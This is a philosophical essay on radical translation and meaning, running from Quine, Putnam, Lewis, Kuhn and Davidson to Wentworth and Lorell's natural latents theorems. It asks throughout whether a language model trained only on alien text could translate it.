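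Quine accepted that two scientific theories can agree on every possible observation, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data, but he thought translation raised a different problem. A physicist always works within some theory and can call sentences true or false from inside it. Someone who wonders what a foreigner meant usually has no particular translation manual in mind, and two manuals may give contrary answers. Quine therefore held that the typical analytical hypothesis lacks even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this is a claim about the facts themselves, namely that there is no correct meaning for better methods to discover.

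That conclusion depends on the premise that behaviour is all there is to meaning. One could object that a bilingual person has the correct translation somewhere in their brain. Quine replied that a second bilingual could pair the sentences differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does. Anyone who thinks that brain states or past contact with rabbits help determine meaning can accept that both manuals fit the behaviour and still hold that one is wrong.

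### A world of three objects

Putnam developed inscrutability into a proof that applies to any language. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates the proof with three words and five things, but three things are enough. Suppose the world contains only a star, a planet and a moon, and Alienese has three names, a word for "glows" and a word for "circles".

| Alienese word | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
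|---|---|---|
| tol | the star | the planet |
| mip | the planet | the moon |
| sarn | the moon | the star |
| vek ("glows") | true of the star | true of the planet |
| dru ("circles") | true of planet and star, and of moon and planet | true of moon and planet, and of star and moon |

On the ordinary reading, "tol vek" means that the star glows, which is true. On the permuted reading, "tol" refers to the planet and "vek" is true of the planet, so the sentence is still true. "Tol dru mip" is false on both readings, because the ordinary list for "dru" doesn't contain the star followed by the planet, and the permuted list doesn't contain the planet followed by the moon.

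To see why this always works, write f for the permutation that takes the star to the planet, the planet to the moon and the moon to the star. A name that referred to a now refers to f(a), and a predicate that was true of the things in a set P is now true of their images, f(P). Because f never sends two things to the same place,

f(a) is in f(P) exactly when a is in P.

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, including those about relations. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three objects. So every sentence keeps its truth value. Three objects allow 3! = 6 readings of this kind, including the ordinary one, and ten objects allow over 3.6 million. Quine used the same construction, and Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it his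 favourite argument for inscrutability.

A permutation could even make the word "cat" apply to cherries. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam didn't believe that reference is this loose. He used the absurd result against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that fits all possible evidence might be false.

The argument threatens a dictionary less than it first seems to. An English version of the permuted reading can translate "tol" as "the planet", but it can't translate "vek" as "glows", because the planet doesn't glow. The entry would have to be something like "is the image under f of a thing that glows". A rival dictionary that used only plain English words would need a rearrangement of the objects that left all the facts unchanged. This small world has no such rearrangement, because only the star glows and only the moon circles something that itself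 circles something else. A book of additions does have one, since its signs can be reversed, as the previous section showed. Whether real texts contain near-symmetries is an empirical question.

### A linguist who can't point or ask

Quine noted that the more firmly a sentence is linked to non-verbal stimulation, the less its translations can diverge. His linguist sees a rabbit when a speaker says "gavagai", and only has to choose between rabbits, their parts and their stages. A language model trained on Alienese starts with no sentences linked to scenes, so at first its evidence leaves open whether "gavagai" means a rabbit, a fox or a thunderstorm. The training loss depends only on tokens, so permuting the referents doesn't change it. Putnam raised a similar problem for the idea that the brain is a computer with an internal language. If understanding that language consists only in running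 a program, and the program refers only to what is inside the computer, it is unclear how the symbols could refer to anything outside.

The alien writers had contact with the things they wrote about, and many philosophers think that such causal connections determine what words refer to. If so, "gavagai" has a definite referent. But the contact took place on another planet and the model has only the resulting text, so it could be impossible for the model to recover that referent.

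The linguist can also ask questions. Suppose a language has words for "animal" and "rabbit". Someone who sees a rabbit and says "rabbit" would also have agreed to "animal", but a linguist who only listened would never learn this. An archive contains only what people chose to write, though a very large one partly makes up for this, because encyclopaedias state that rabbits are animals and stories contain questions with answers.

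Text is better evidence for words that people learn mainly from other words. Quine thought that English speakers keep their use of "bachelor" consistent through its connection with "unmarried man". Scientific terms such as "momentum" have many connections of this kind. Quine nevertheless placed theoretical sentences among the hardest to translate. His example was "Neutrinos lack mass". To put it into the language of people without physics, a translator would have to invent words or stretch the meanings of old ones. When both sides have written physics books, theoretical sentences may well be among the easiest to translate. A mass ratio helps identify the words for "proton" and "electron", but a decoder who has never seen a gavagai has no such number to help identify that word.

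### Natural kinds and simple dictionaries

One reply to Putnam is that words refer to the things that cause us to use them. Putnam answered that this only adds another piece of theory, and that a permutation can reinterpret its word "causes" like any other. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), thought this answer confused two demands. A constraint on reference requires words to have the right connection to things, not merely that the sentence describing that connection come out true.

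Lewis preferred a constraint based on the things themselves. He held that some classifications follow real similarities and differences in nature, and that these are more eligible to be what a word means. The properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible. Other things are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to define them in terms of physics, so cats and puddles are less eligible than mass but more eligible than a random collection of objects. On his account, the correct interpretation best balances making the speakers' theory true with giving their words eligible referents. In the world of three objects, "glows" is therefore a better reading of "vek" than "is the image of a thing that glows".

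A decoder relies on something like this even to read arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts addition with "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when that is below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every library contains a largest worked sum, so a decoder could read an alien plus sign as addition up to that size and as an operation that always gives 5 beyond it. This reading would fit every sum in the library, but no sensible decoder would consider it.

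But Lewis accepted that a moderate amount of indeterminacy would remain. Of rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts he wrote that they seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". His constraint therefore excludes cherries as a meaning for "cat" but leaves Quine's own example almost untouched. It also gives the most help with words like "hydrogen", for which there are already numbers to check, and the least with an alien ceremony that has many similar neighbours. (*Against Magnetism* (2013) disputes that Lewis ever held the general view that meaning depends partly on use and partly on naturalness.)

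A translator who doubts that nature has preferred classifications can choose the shorter translation manual. Minsky's argument about the word "green" was a version of this reply. It is very effective against arbitrary permutations. If Alienese texts mention a million objects, specifying a typical permutation of them takes over 18 million bits that the ordinary dictionary doesn't need.

However, simplicity doesn't rule out short rearrangements, such as swapping "left" and "right", which takes one extra line. What counts as simple also depends on the starting vocabulary. English speakers define a rabbit stage as a slice of a rabbit's life, whereas beings who thought in stages would define a rabbit as a connected series of them. Quine knew that linguists prefer to match a short word with "rabbit" and a long one with "rabbit part". He had no objection, as long as nobody mistook the preference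 for a law about how people speak. Simplicity gives translators a good way to choose among the translations that the evidence leaves open.

### White rabbits

Gareth Evans objected in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that some of Quine's alternative translations fail once words combine. Suppose people accept "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the tail would be a white gavagai, and they should accept it in the second case too.

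A defender of Quine can translate "white" as "part of a white animal". But the same people also talk about white huts and white stones, so the translation must be "part of a white thing". A rabbit's white tail is itself a white thing, so the problem returns. The defender must then specify that only whole animals, huts and stones count. This translation relies on the idea of a whole rabbit, so it is hard to see what the defender gains by denying that the speakers have a word for one. Evans wanted a theory of a language to explain how its speakers use and understand new combinations of words, and by that standard the ordinary translation, "rabbit", does better.

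A decoder with only text could also use Evans's argument, because a large library will contain many combinations of adjectives and nouns. But it doesn't work against a full permutation. If f moves the referents of "white" and "gavagai" together, the things that are both white and gavagais move with them, so every combination still fits. The argument rules out alternatives that reinterpret a few words at a time, but ruling out those that reinterpret everything is left to Lewis's constraint or a preference for simplicity.

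### Differences that a translator can ignore

Suppose two translation manuals lead to the same predictions about everything the aliens will write and do. One translates an alien warning as being about a rabbit in the vegetable garden, and the other as being about an undetached rabbit part there. A gardener given either translation will look in the same place and find the same animal, so a translator has no practical reason to care which manual is right.

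Quine granted that two such manuals are in a sense equivalent as wholes, and that they conflict only when someone compares their sentences out of context. He also pointed out that the same reinterpretation is possible within English. With enough ingenuity, one could attribute bizarre beliefs to an English-speaking neighbour without contradicting anything the neighbour says. If "rabbit" is as inscrutable as "gavagai", then by translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" we understand the foreign speaker no less well than we understand the neighbour.

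Accepting this reply means giving up a uniquely correct translation, and the reply covers only manuals that agree on every prediction. It doesn't cover the left-right swap, because an engineer who followed the swapped instructions would build the mirror image of the machine. Two dictionaries may also agree on the whole library but disagree about the next message from the star. That is ordinary underdetermination, and more text can help with it. Mixing manuals is another risk, even if each manual is harmless by itself, because a language model that followed one in one answer and the other in the next could contradict itself about the same passage.

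Quine's thesis still allows some translations to be better than others. He never doubted that complete radical translation takes place, and he said that analytical hypotheses are not capricious. "Thunderstorm" is a wrong translation of "Gavagai" by his tests. He also advised translators to suspect their work when it makes people say startlingly false things, a principle that Donald Davidson later made central to his theory of interpretation. But Quine thought no one could tell how much of a translator's success comes from real similarity between the two peoples and how much from the translator's skill, and he doubted that the question made sense.

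The astronomers could therefore have a translation that lets them follow alien chemistry, build alien machines and predict the next message, even if no fact makes it the only correct one. The thesis also allows a model to use one set of concepts for both languages. But another model trained on the same texts could connect the languages differently and predict equally well, so neither model's concepts would show whether the aliens themselves divide the world into rabbits or rabbit stages.

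## The case that some languages cannot be fully translated

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), wrote in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that most of Quine's arguments for many rival translations could equally well show that there is often no translation at all.

Kuhn came to the idea through old scientific texts with passages that seemed to make no sense. He found that many of them became reasonable once he recovered the older meanings of a few words. In Aristotle, for example, the word translated as "motion" covers every change between two end points, so an acorn's growth into an oak would count. Kuhn called two theories incommensurable if no single language could state both in full. He took the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number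 of times into both. One can still measure the diagonal as accurately as one likes, and an untranslatable statement can also have close approximations.

Kuhn used "translation" in a strict sense. For each sentence in its context, a translation manual would have to give a sentence in the other language that can replace it without changing whether it is true. Professional translators often settle for less or add a footnote.

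### Kinds that cut across each other

McDonough (2003) describes how Kuhn, in the last fifteen years of his career, increasingly located the problem in kind terms, which are words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) proposed the no-overlap principle for these terms: two kinds can share members only if one kind contains the other. Every dog is an animal, for example, but no dog is a cat. When naturalists met the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, they had to change what it took to be a mammal rather than just add a label to their list.

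Two languages can each obey this principle and still sort the same things into kinds that partly overlap. Ptolemy's planets were the seven bodies that wander against the stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. The two kinds share five members, but neither contains the other, so a follower of Ptolemy couldn't adopt the Copernican kind alongside his own. Kuhn concluded that Ptolemy's vocabulary can't express what Copernicans meant by "planets travel around the sun".

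A follower of Ptolemy could list the six Copernican planets, including the Earth, and say that they all travel around the Sun. The list would pick out the right bodies, but it would leave out that Copernicans thought of them as one kind and would have expected a newly discovered member to behave like the rest. Listing is a stronger objection to another of Kuhn's examples, which he took from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette", and no single French statement is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. But a French sentence that joined the words with "or" would come very close.

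Kuhn thought that such failures were always local, because two vocabularies have to agree over large areas for a speaker of one to learn the other. He considered "gold" a word with nearly the same place in every language, because gold is widespread, useful and easy to recognise, which makes it a promising anchor. His discussion of water is less encouraging. To a chemist in 1750, water was essentially a liquid, and ice and steam were different substances, whereas the formula H₂O applies to all three. A decoder might therefore learn from an alien chemistry book which molecule a word is connected with, but not whether the word also applies to ice. On a very cold planet, for example, the most common word for that molecule might mean a kind of rock.

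### Dephlogisticated air

Chemists before the 1780s explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar went out because the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. Descartes Agonistes' *Was Oxygen Discovered or Constructed by Lavoisier* (2020) explains that it was sensible to infer that this gas contained less phlogiston than common air and so had room for more. Priestley called the gas "dephlogisticated air". We call it "oxygen", but whether our word translates his term depends on the sentence in which he used it.

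| What a phlogiston chemist might say | With "oxygen" or another modern term |
|---|---|
| A mouse stays conscious longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air | True of oxygen, with nothing important lost |
| One sample of air is more dephlogisticated than another | Roughly, "contains a larger share of oxygen" |
| Dephlogisticated nitrous air can be made from nitrous air | The first gas is nitrous oxide and the second is nitric oxide, so "oxygen" is wrong |
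| Candles burn well in dephlogisticated air because it has room for phlogiston | "Oxygen has room for phlogiston" leaves the explanation untranslated |

The second rendering puts the samples in the right order but changes what is being compared. According to Waseda University's *Chemical Revolution*, Priestley thought of different airs as modifications of a single substance that differed only in degree. A modern chemist compares mixtures of different gases.

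A decoder can't translate "dephlogisticated" in isolation. With common air, the word goes with more oxygen. But of the two nitrous gases that Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* identifies, the "dephlogisticated" one is nitrous oxide, which has one oxygen atom for every two nitrogen atoms, while nitric oxide has one for each. Priestley chose the name because a candle burned well in the gas, which made sense in his theory. A translator who had learned the rule from common air would wrongly conclude that nitrous oxide has proportionally more oxygen than nitric oxide.

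The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested translating each occurrence of a term separately. When Priestley describes the gas in his jar, "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen. When he means whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, it refers to nothing, because there is no phlogiston. Kuhn answered in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) that this is interpretation, not translation, and that Kitcher had made sameness of reference the only test of meaning. If Priestley argues from one sentence to the next, and the translation has "oxygen" in the first and a different term or a blank in the second, the reader can't see why he thought one supported the other. A chemist could repeat the experiment from Kitcher's translation, but a historian would need the old vocabulary to follow the reasoning.

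Even so, Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly and that some of its central terms can count as referring. For instance, when a metal turned to powder in a fire, Priestley said that it lost phlogiston, and we say that it combined with oxygen. A translator could render many sentences by matching the processes, without finding anything that matches phlogiston itself. That method would be useful for translating alien theories that turn out to be wrong, or our own theories if the aliens have more accurate ones.

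### Learning a language without being able to translate it

Kuhn believed that with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, including the language of old science. But this requires learning the second language, and someone who has learned it may still be unable to translate it into the first. Someone who has learned phlogiston chemistry can discuss the air in Priestley's jar as Priestley would have, and then as a modern chemist would. They have to remember which vocabulary they are using, because mixing the two causes confusion.

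Students of Newtonian mechanics, for example, learn "force" and "mass" together, from examples and from laws that contain both words, such as force equals mass times acceleration. They aren't given definitions from which they could work out everything else. They also have to regroup familiar cases. Before Newton, a wheel that kept turning was an example of motion without force, while steady motion in a straight line needed a force. Newton's mechanics reverses both judgements. A translator can't convey these changes by revising the dictionary entry for one word.

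A language model learns much as Kuhn's historian does, from many examples of words in use and without a manual that matches words across the two languages. The model in the thought experiment could therefore be bilingual in Kuhn's sense, able to discuss an alien science faultlessly in Alienese but with no English sentence that has the same meaning. Its training also penalises it for confusing the two vocabularies, since no document mixes the languages. If an engineer asked for a translation anyway, the model might give the nearest English sentence without indicating that the meaning differs.

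A model could still use one ontology for two incommensurable languages. The no-overlap principle is about how communities use their words, and a neural network's internal representations need not follow it. The model could represent Ptolemy's seven planets and our eight as overlapping groups within a single set of celestial bodies, as a historian of astronomy does.

The model also differs from Kuhn's historian in that it learns Alienese directly from Alienese text, which makes the problem harder. A human learner approaches a second language from a first one and needs large areas of agreement between them. The model could therefore become fluent in a language that has too little in common with English for any human to learn.

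### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we could never have grounds for saying that a language was untranslatable. He was arguing against the idea that different peoples see the world through different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories. He proposed that two languages express the same scheme if speakers can translate each into the other. If so, we could not translate any significant part of a language that expressed an entirely foreign scheme.

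Davidson thought that if we can't interpret an activity at all, we have no reason to call it speech, but he wanted an argument for this. He therefore looked for ways to recognise a language without translating it, and considered two.

The first is that a language organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and it is hard to see what organising the closet itself would mean. Likewise, a language that organises the world has to sort the things in it. To say that aliens sort the same things differently, we have to identify those things in their language and in ours, which already requires a good deal of successful translation.

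The second is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits all possible experience. Davidson argued that this adds nothing to saying that the theory is true. A foreign scheme would then be a body of sentences that were largely true but untranslatable, and he doubted that we understand truth well enough without translation to make sense of this. He relied on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. An adequate account of truth for a language must produce, for every sentence, a statement like this one from the small world of three objects:

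"Tol vek" is true if and only if the star glows.

In Tarski's schema, "s is true if and only if p", p is a translation of the sentence that s names. If a sentence could not be translated, nobody could fill in p, and Davidson thought we would then have no clear idea of what it would mean to call that sentence true.

Davidson also considered whether small differences between languages could add up. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no one can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

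An engineer is in a similar position when a model outputs the claim, in English, that a passage of Alienese has no English equivalent. But the engineer can check some of the model's other claims. If experiments based on its translations of alien chemistry worked, its claim about the difficult passage would deserve some trust, though it could still be wrong.

Davidson then turned to partial failure, where we can translate some of a language but not the rest. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. The friend may have misjudged the mast, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the friend had a clear view, the second is more likely. We have to work out what people mean and what they believe together, because we need some idea of each to work out the other.

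Davidson thought that interpretation can't start without the principle of charity, the assumption that speakers are right about most things by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter matches sentences that speakers accept with circumstances that would make them true, and allows for mistakes that have an obvious explanation. But the same evidence allows any remaining disagreement to be described in two ways. We can say that Priestley had a false belief about oxygen, or that he had a different concept. Davidson held that no clear line separates the two, and that no principle or evidence can force us to say the difference is in belief. Since interpretation has to start from broad agreement, he concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

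This doesn't establish the optimistic answer about Alienese. Davidson warned against saying that all speakers share one scheme, because if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one." Charity also helps less when a decoder has only a library. A decoder who tests possible values for alien digits on thousands of sums is already charitable in assuming that most printed sums are correct. But assuming that an alien diary is truthful about yesterday's weather doesn't much help a decoder who doesn't know what the weather was.

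### Truths that humans could not grasp

Davidson and Kuhn disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Davidson granted that translation can fail locally, as long as enough of the surrounding language can be translated to make the failure clear. By 1990 Kuhn claimed little more than local failures, and he too thought that languages we can learn must largely agree with ours.

Davidson and Kuhn still disagreed about how to describe the gaps. Davidson would count a scheme as foreign only if its sentences could be largely true but untranslatable. Kuhn thought the first question was whether a sentence could be true or false at all in a given vocabulary. Priestley would have used an experiment to test whether one air held more phlogiston than another, but a modern chemist wouldn't test this at all. Davidson could reply that the chemist thinks all such claims are false, but this fits poorly with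 how chemists would treat the question.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson had confused what exists with what we could think about. He imagined a community of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. If one of them wondered whether some truths were beyond their grasp, the correct answer would be yes, even though none of them could state an example. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we never could.

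Filcheva (2017) rejects one version of this possibility in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*. She argues that it is incoherent to suppose there are truths whose form humans could never represent, though she does not deny that some aspects of reality might be beyond us in another sense. Nagel's nine-year-olds seem to be a less extreme case, because they may well understand sentences of the same form as those of relativity and lack only the concepts.

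For Alienese, Nagel's point weakens the step from "we could never tell" to "there is no such thing". We could also have evidence that a text means something before anyone had translated a word of it. Archaeologists were confident that Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, was writing long before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Davidson could answer that this shows only that a text can be untranslated, not that it can be untranslatable. But suppose that a decoder could read the arithmetic and chemistry in the alien library, while other books by the same writers, with the same grammar, resisted every attempt. A reasonable person would think that these books also meant something, and might eventually suspect that no human could understand it. Davidson's argument is much more convincing against a wholly untranslatable language than against one that is untranslatable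 only in parts.

### Whether the translator may add words

In the 1970s, the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz defended the principle of effability, according to which every human language has a sentence for every thought that can be true or false. If he was right, any two human languages can be fully translated into each other.

Taken literally, the principle conflicts with a result about infinite sets. For each real number, there is a proposition that it is greater than zero. The real numbers are uncountable, so no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. The finite sentences of a language can all go on one infinite list, so there are too few of them to express all these propositions. A defender can limit the principle to thoughts that somebody could have. Alienese would have the same limit if its sentences are finite, so the argument gives no reason to think that it can express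 more than English.

The serious counterexamples come from ordinary languages. Amy Rose Deal (2011) studied Nez Perce, an Indigenous language of the northwestern United States. On her analysis, it has a suffix for what is possible or allowed but no counterpart for what is required, so it has no direct equivalent of "she doesn't have to go". *Philosophy and Translatability* finds that the counterexamples linguists have proposed have severe consequences for the exact form of Katz's effability principle, but that the data are often hard to interpret and slightly weaker principles might survive. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* maintains that one counterexample would refute effability, but that nobody has produced one.

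People reach such different verdicts on translatability partly because they disagree about what a translator may do to the target language. The linguist Roman Jakobson held in 1959 that all cognitive experience can be conveyed in any existing language, but he allowed translators to borrow words, coin new ones and extend the meanings of old ones. His examples included Chukchi, a language of northeastern Siberia, whose speakers had begun to call a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Someone who had never seen a screw would probably imagine a nail that spins. The phrase became a good translation when Chukchi speakers learned what it referred to, and by then their language had gained a new term.

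Full translation fails even between neighbouring languages and periods if translators have to use the existing vocabulary, as Kuhn's examples show. But letting them add any word they like makes translation trivial. An English speaker could import the Alienese word "dru" and write "the planet drus the star", which would be a translation in name only. The claim that any two languages about the same world are translatable is therefore useful only if it includes an account of how the new words get their meaning.

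New words defined in existing English make a translation shorter but don't let it express anything more, because a reader can always replace them with their definitions. Words that people learn from examples, as physics students learn "force", add something new. If English can add words of this second kind, it is much easier to defend the claim that any two languages can be translated into each other, and Kuhn could agree with most of that claim. He would only insist that the result is an enlarged English, and that speakers must keep some of the additions apart from the rest of the language, as modern English speakers already do with "phlogiston".

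The remaining dispute is whether people could learn the words. There is good reason to think they could learn those of any human language, since children learn whichever language surrounds them. Katz based his confidence on a capacity for language that all humans inherit. Aliens don't share that inheritance, so effability among human languages is weak evidence that English could be extended to cover Alienese. Some alien terms may be no harder to learn than "force", but others may depend on a sense that humans lack or on more distinctions than a human can keep in mind at once. A model might use such a term correctly in a million Alienese sentences and still be unable to teach it to anyone.

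## The case that minds predicting the same world come to share concepts

How much of an alien vocabulary people could learn depends on how closely the aliens' concepts resemble human ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects a close resemblance. Someone describing a mountain to a distant traveller omits nearly every detail, such as the position of each stone, and keeps the few facts that matter far away, such as the mountain's height and whether the pass is open. Wentworth thinks that such short summaries exist for most of the world, and that science could hardly work otherwise. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

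The path of one air molecule has no effect that anyone a metre away could predict, because collisions scramble it almost at once. But the air pressure in a tyre affects how the whole car handles. Any mind that needs to predict cars benefits from tracking the pressure and ignoring the molecules, whether that mind evolved or was trained. Minsky expected minds to converge because there are few simple ideas to find. On Wentworth's account, the structure of the world determines which summaries are useful.

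The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, summarises it as a claim about "a wide variety of cognitive systems", and a defender can always answer that a mind with different concepts falls outside that variety. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced part of the hypothesis with theorems, but they still begin from observed convergence. For example, babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down its possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between trained neural networks, as well as the Platonic representation hypothesis that different networks come to encode the world alike.

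### Two observers of one gas

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they assign probabilities to everything and revise them by the rules of probability. Each has a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These could be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated parts of a tank of gas. The two agents agree on how to divide the data into these parts, and they give every combination of outcomes the same probability:

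P(X₁, X₂) in Alice's model = P(X₁, X₂) in Bob's model.

Alice and Bob may disagree about everything outside the tank. They may also explain the gas with different latent variables, A for Alice and B for Bob. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that accounts for patterns in the data. Quine's indeterminacy could arise here, because two models can make the same predictions and have nothing else in common.

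The first condition on a latent is mediation, which requires the parts of the data to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).

If Alice doesn't know the temperature of the gas, finding fast molecules in one part gives her reason to expect fast molecules in the other. Once she knows the temperature, studying the first part no longer helps her predict the second, because chaotic collisions have erased every other connection between them.

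The second condition is redundancy. Each part alone must determine the latent, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature very nearly meets this condition too. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within a few billionths of its value. Anyone who measures one small part of the tank therefore knows the temperature of the rest.

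Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Many variables meet only one. For example, the colour of a bike is redundant across small patches of a photograph because each patch shows it. But the patches may also share the light of a cloudy day, so colour alone doesn't explain everything they have in common. The two parts of the data can also be two moments. An hour after someone stirs milk into tea, the swirls have gone but the amount of milk is the same, so the amount is a natural latent between the earlier cup and the later one.

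### Why Bob's explanation contains Alice's

Theorem 1 is that a latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's latent B satisfies mediation and Alice's latent A satisfies redundancy. Once B is fixed at any value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal A, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. A therefore has only one possible value for each value of B, which means A is a function of B.

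Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that any information connecting X₁ with X₂ has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator must carry anything an observer can learn both from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

Bob may never have thought about temperature, and might explain the gas by the average energy of a molecule or by something much stranger. As long as his latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, someone who knows its value could calculate the temperature. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information, and also the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same data, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how their values are labeled.

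The theorems limit how much two accounts of the same observations can differ, which partly answers Quine. They don't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part, because both readings give the same variable.

### What Alice can guarantee

Alice usually won't know which latent Bob uses. She wants a guarantee that her latent, A, is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, provided that their predictions agree. By Theorem 2, if A satisfies mediation, she has this guarantee if and only if A is a natural latent.

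The "if" half follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if" half, Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent. Once he knows X₁, it no longer varies, so it is independent of X₂ and the mediation condition holds. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so A must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂. A is therefore redundant, since redundancy means being a function of each part alone.

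The theorem needs the assumption that A mediates because otherwise a constant would qualify, as a commenter on the *Natural Latents* post pointed out. A tautology such as "the tank is a tank" is a function of anything Bob might believe, even though it explains nothing.

Bob's odd choice of latent also shows that the guarantee does not ensure a shared concept. If he memorises every molecule in one part of the tank, what he knows determines the temperature, but he has no concept of temperature and no word for it. Wentworth and Lorell rely on an informal argument to explain why minds would share the concept. A mind with limited capacity between its inputs and its predictions will tend to keep only the smallest mediator, and a mind that must work with some inputs missing will tend to track what is redundant. A natural latent is both, so both pressures favour it. This argument seems plausible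 for brains and neural networks, but it is not a proof.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, its natural latents over those parts will carry over to any new theory that explains the connection between them. To test this on Priestley's chemistry, let X₁ be how well a candle burns in a sample of gas, and X₂ how long a mouse stays conscious in it. For mixtures of common air and oxygen, each result is a good guide to the other. Suppose that one quantity, roughly how well the gas supports burning and breathing, accounts for the connection. Priestley's degree of dephlogistication and the modern share of oxygen must then both determine that quantity, however much the theories differ otherwise. But a candle burns well in nitrous oxide while a mouse suffocates, so the guarantee does not extend to that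 gas, which is also the one for which translating "dephlogisticated" as "with more oxygen" failed.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions lead to a small error in the conclusion. They measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Without this result, the theorems would be of little use, because exact natural latents are rare.

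Their example is a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1, meaning the coin's probability of heads, is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median.

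The exceptions come from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Carol should therefore be unsure of the other batch's median only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, and that range covers 0.06 of the possibilities. Inside it she has about one bit of uncertainty, so on average she has about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By Theorem 1, the bias determines the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

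0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

More careful accounting reduces this to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median without any error.

Carol's median is still not a natural latent. Even if she learns that heads outnumbered tails in both batches, a count of 900 heads in the first still makes a count near 900 likely in the second. On her assumptions, nearly three bits of dependence remain. The bias, by contrast, explains all the dependence, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. It satisfies a looser, "stochastic" definition, which only requires each batch alone to give about as good an estimate as both together. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* makes this point with a coin whose label states its bias. For latents that meet this looser definition, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* derives a weaker guarantee that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's plus some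 independent noise.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error. They offered the $500 for a proof and later announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. That proof had a fatal flaw, and they published a new one in August 2026.

The proven error bound also depends on how someone divides the data. It grows with the number of observables, so it is poor for 1,000 die rolls treated separately and much better for the same rolls treated as two groups of 500.

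### Almost the same predictions

The tolerance for error doesn't extend to the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found the counterexample themselves, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their example, a million random bits go into a channel and a million come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

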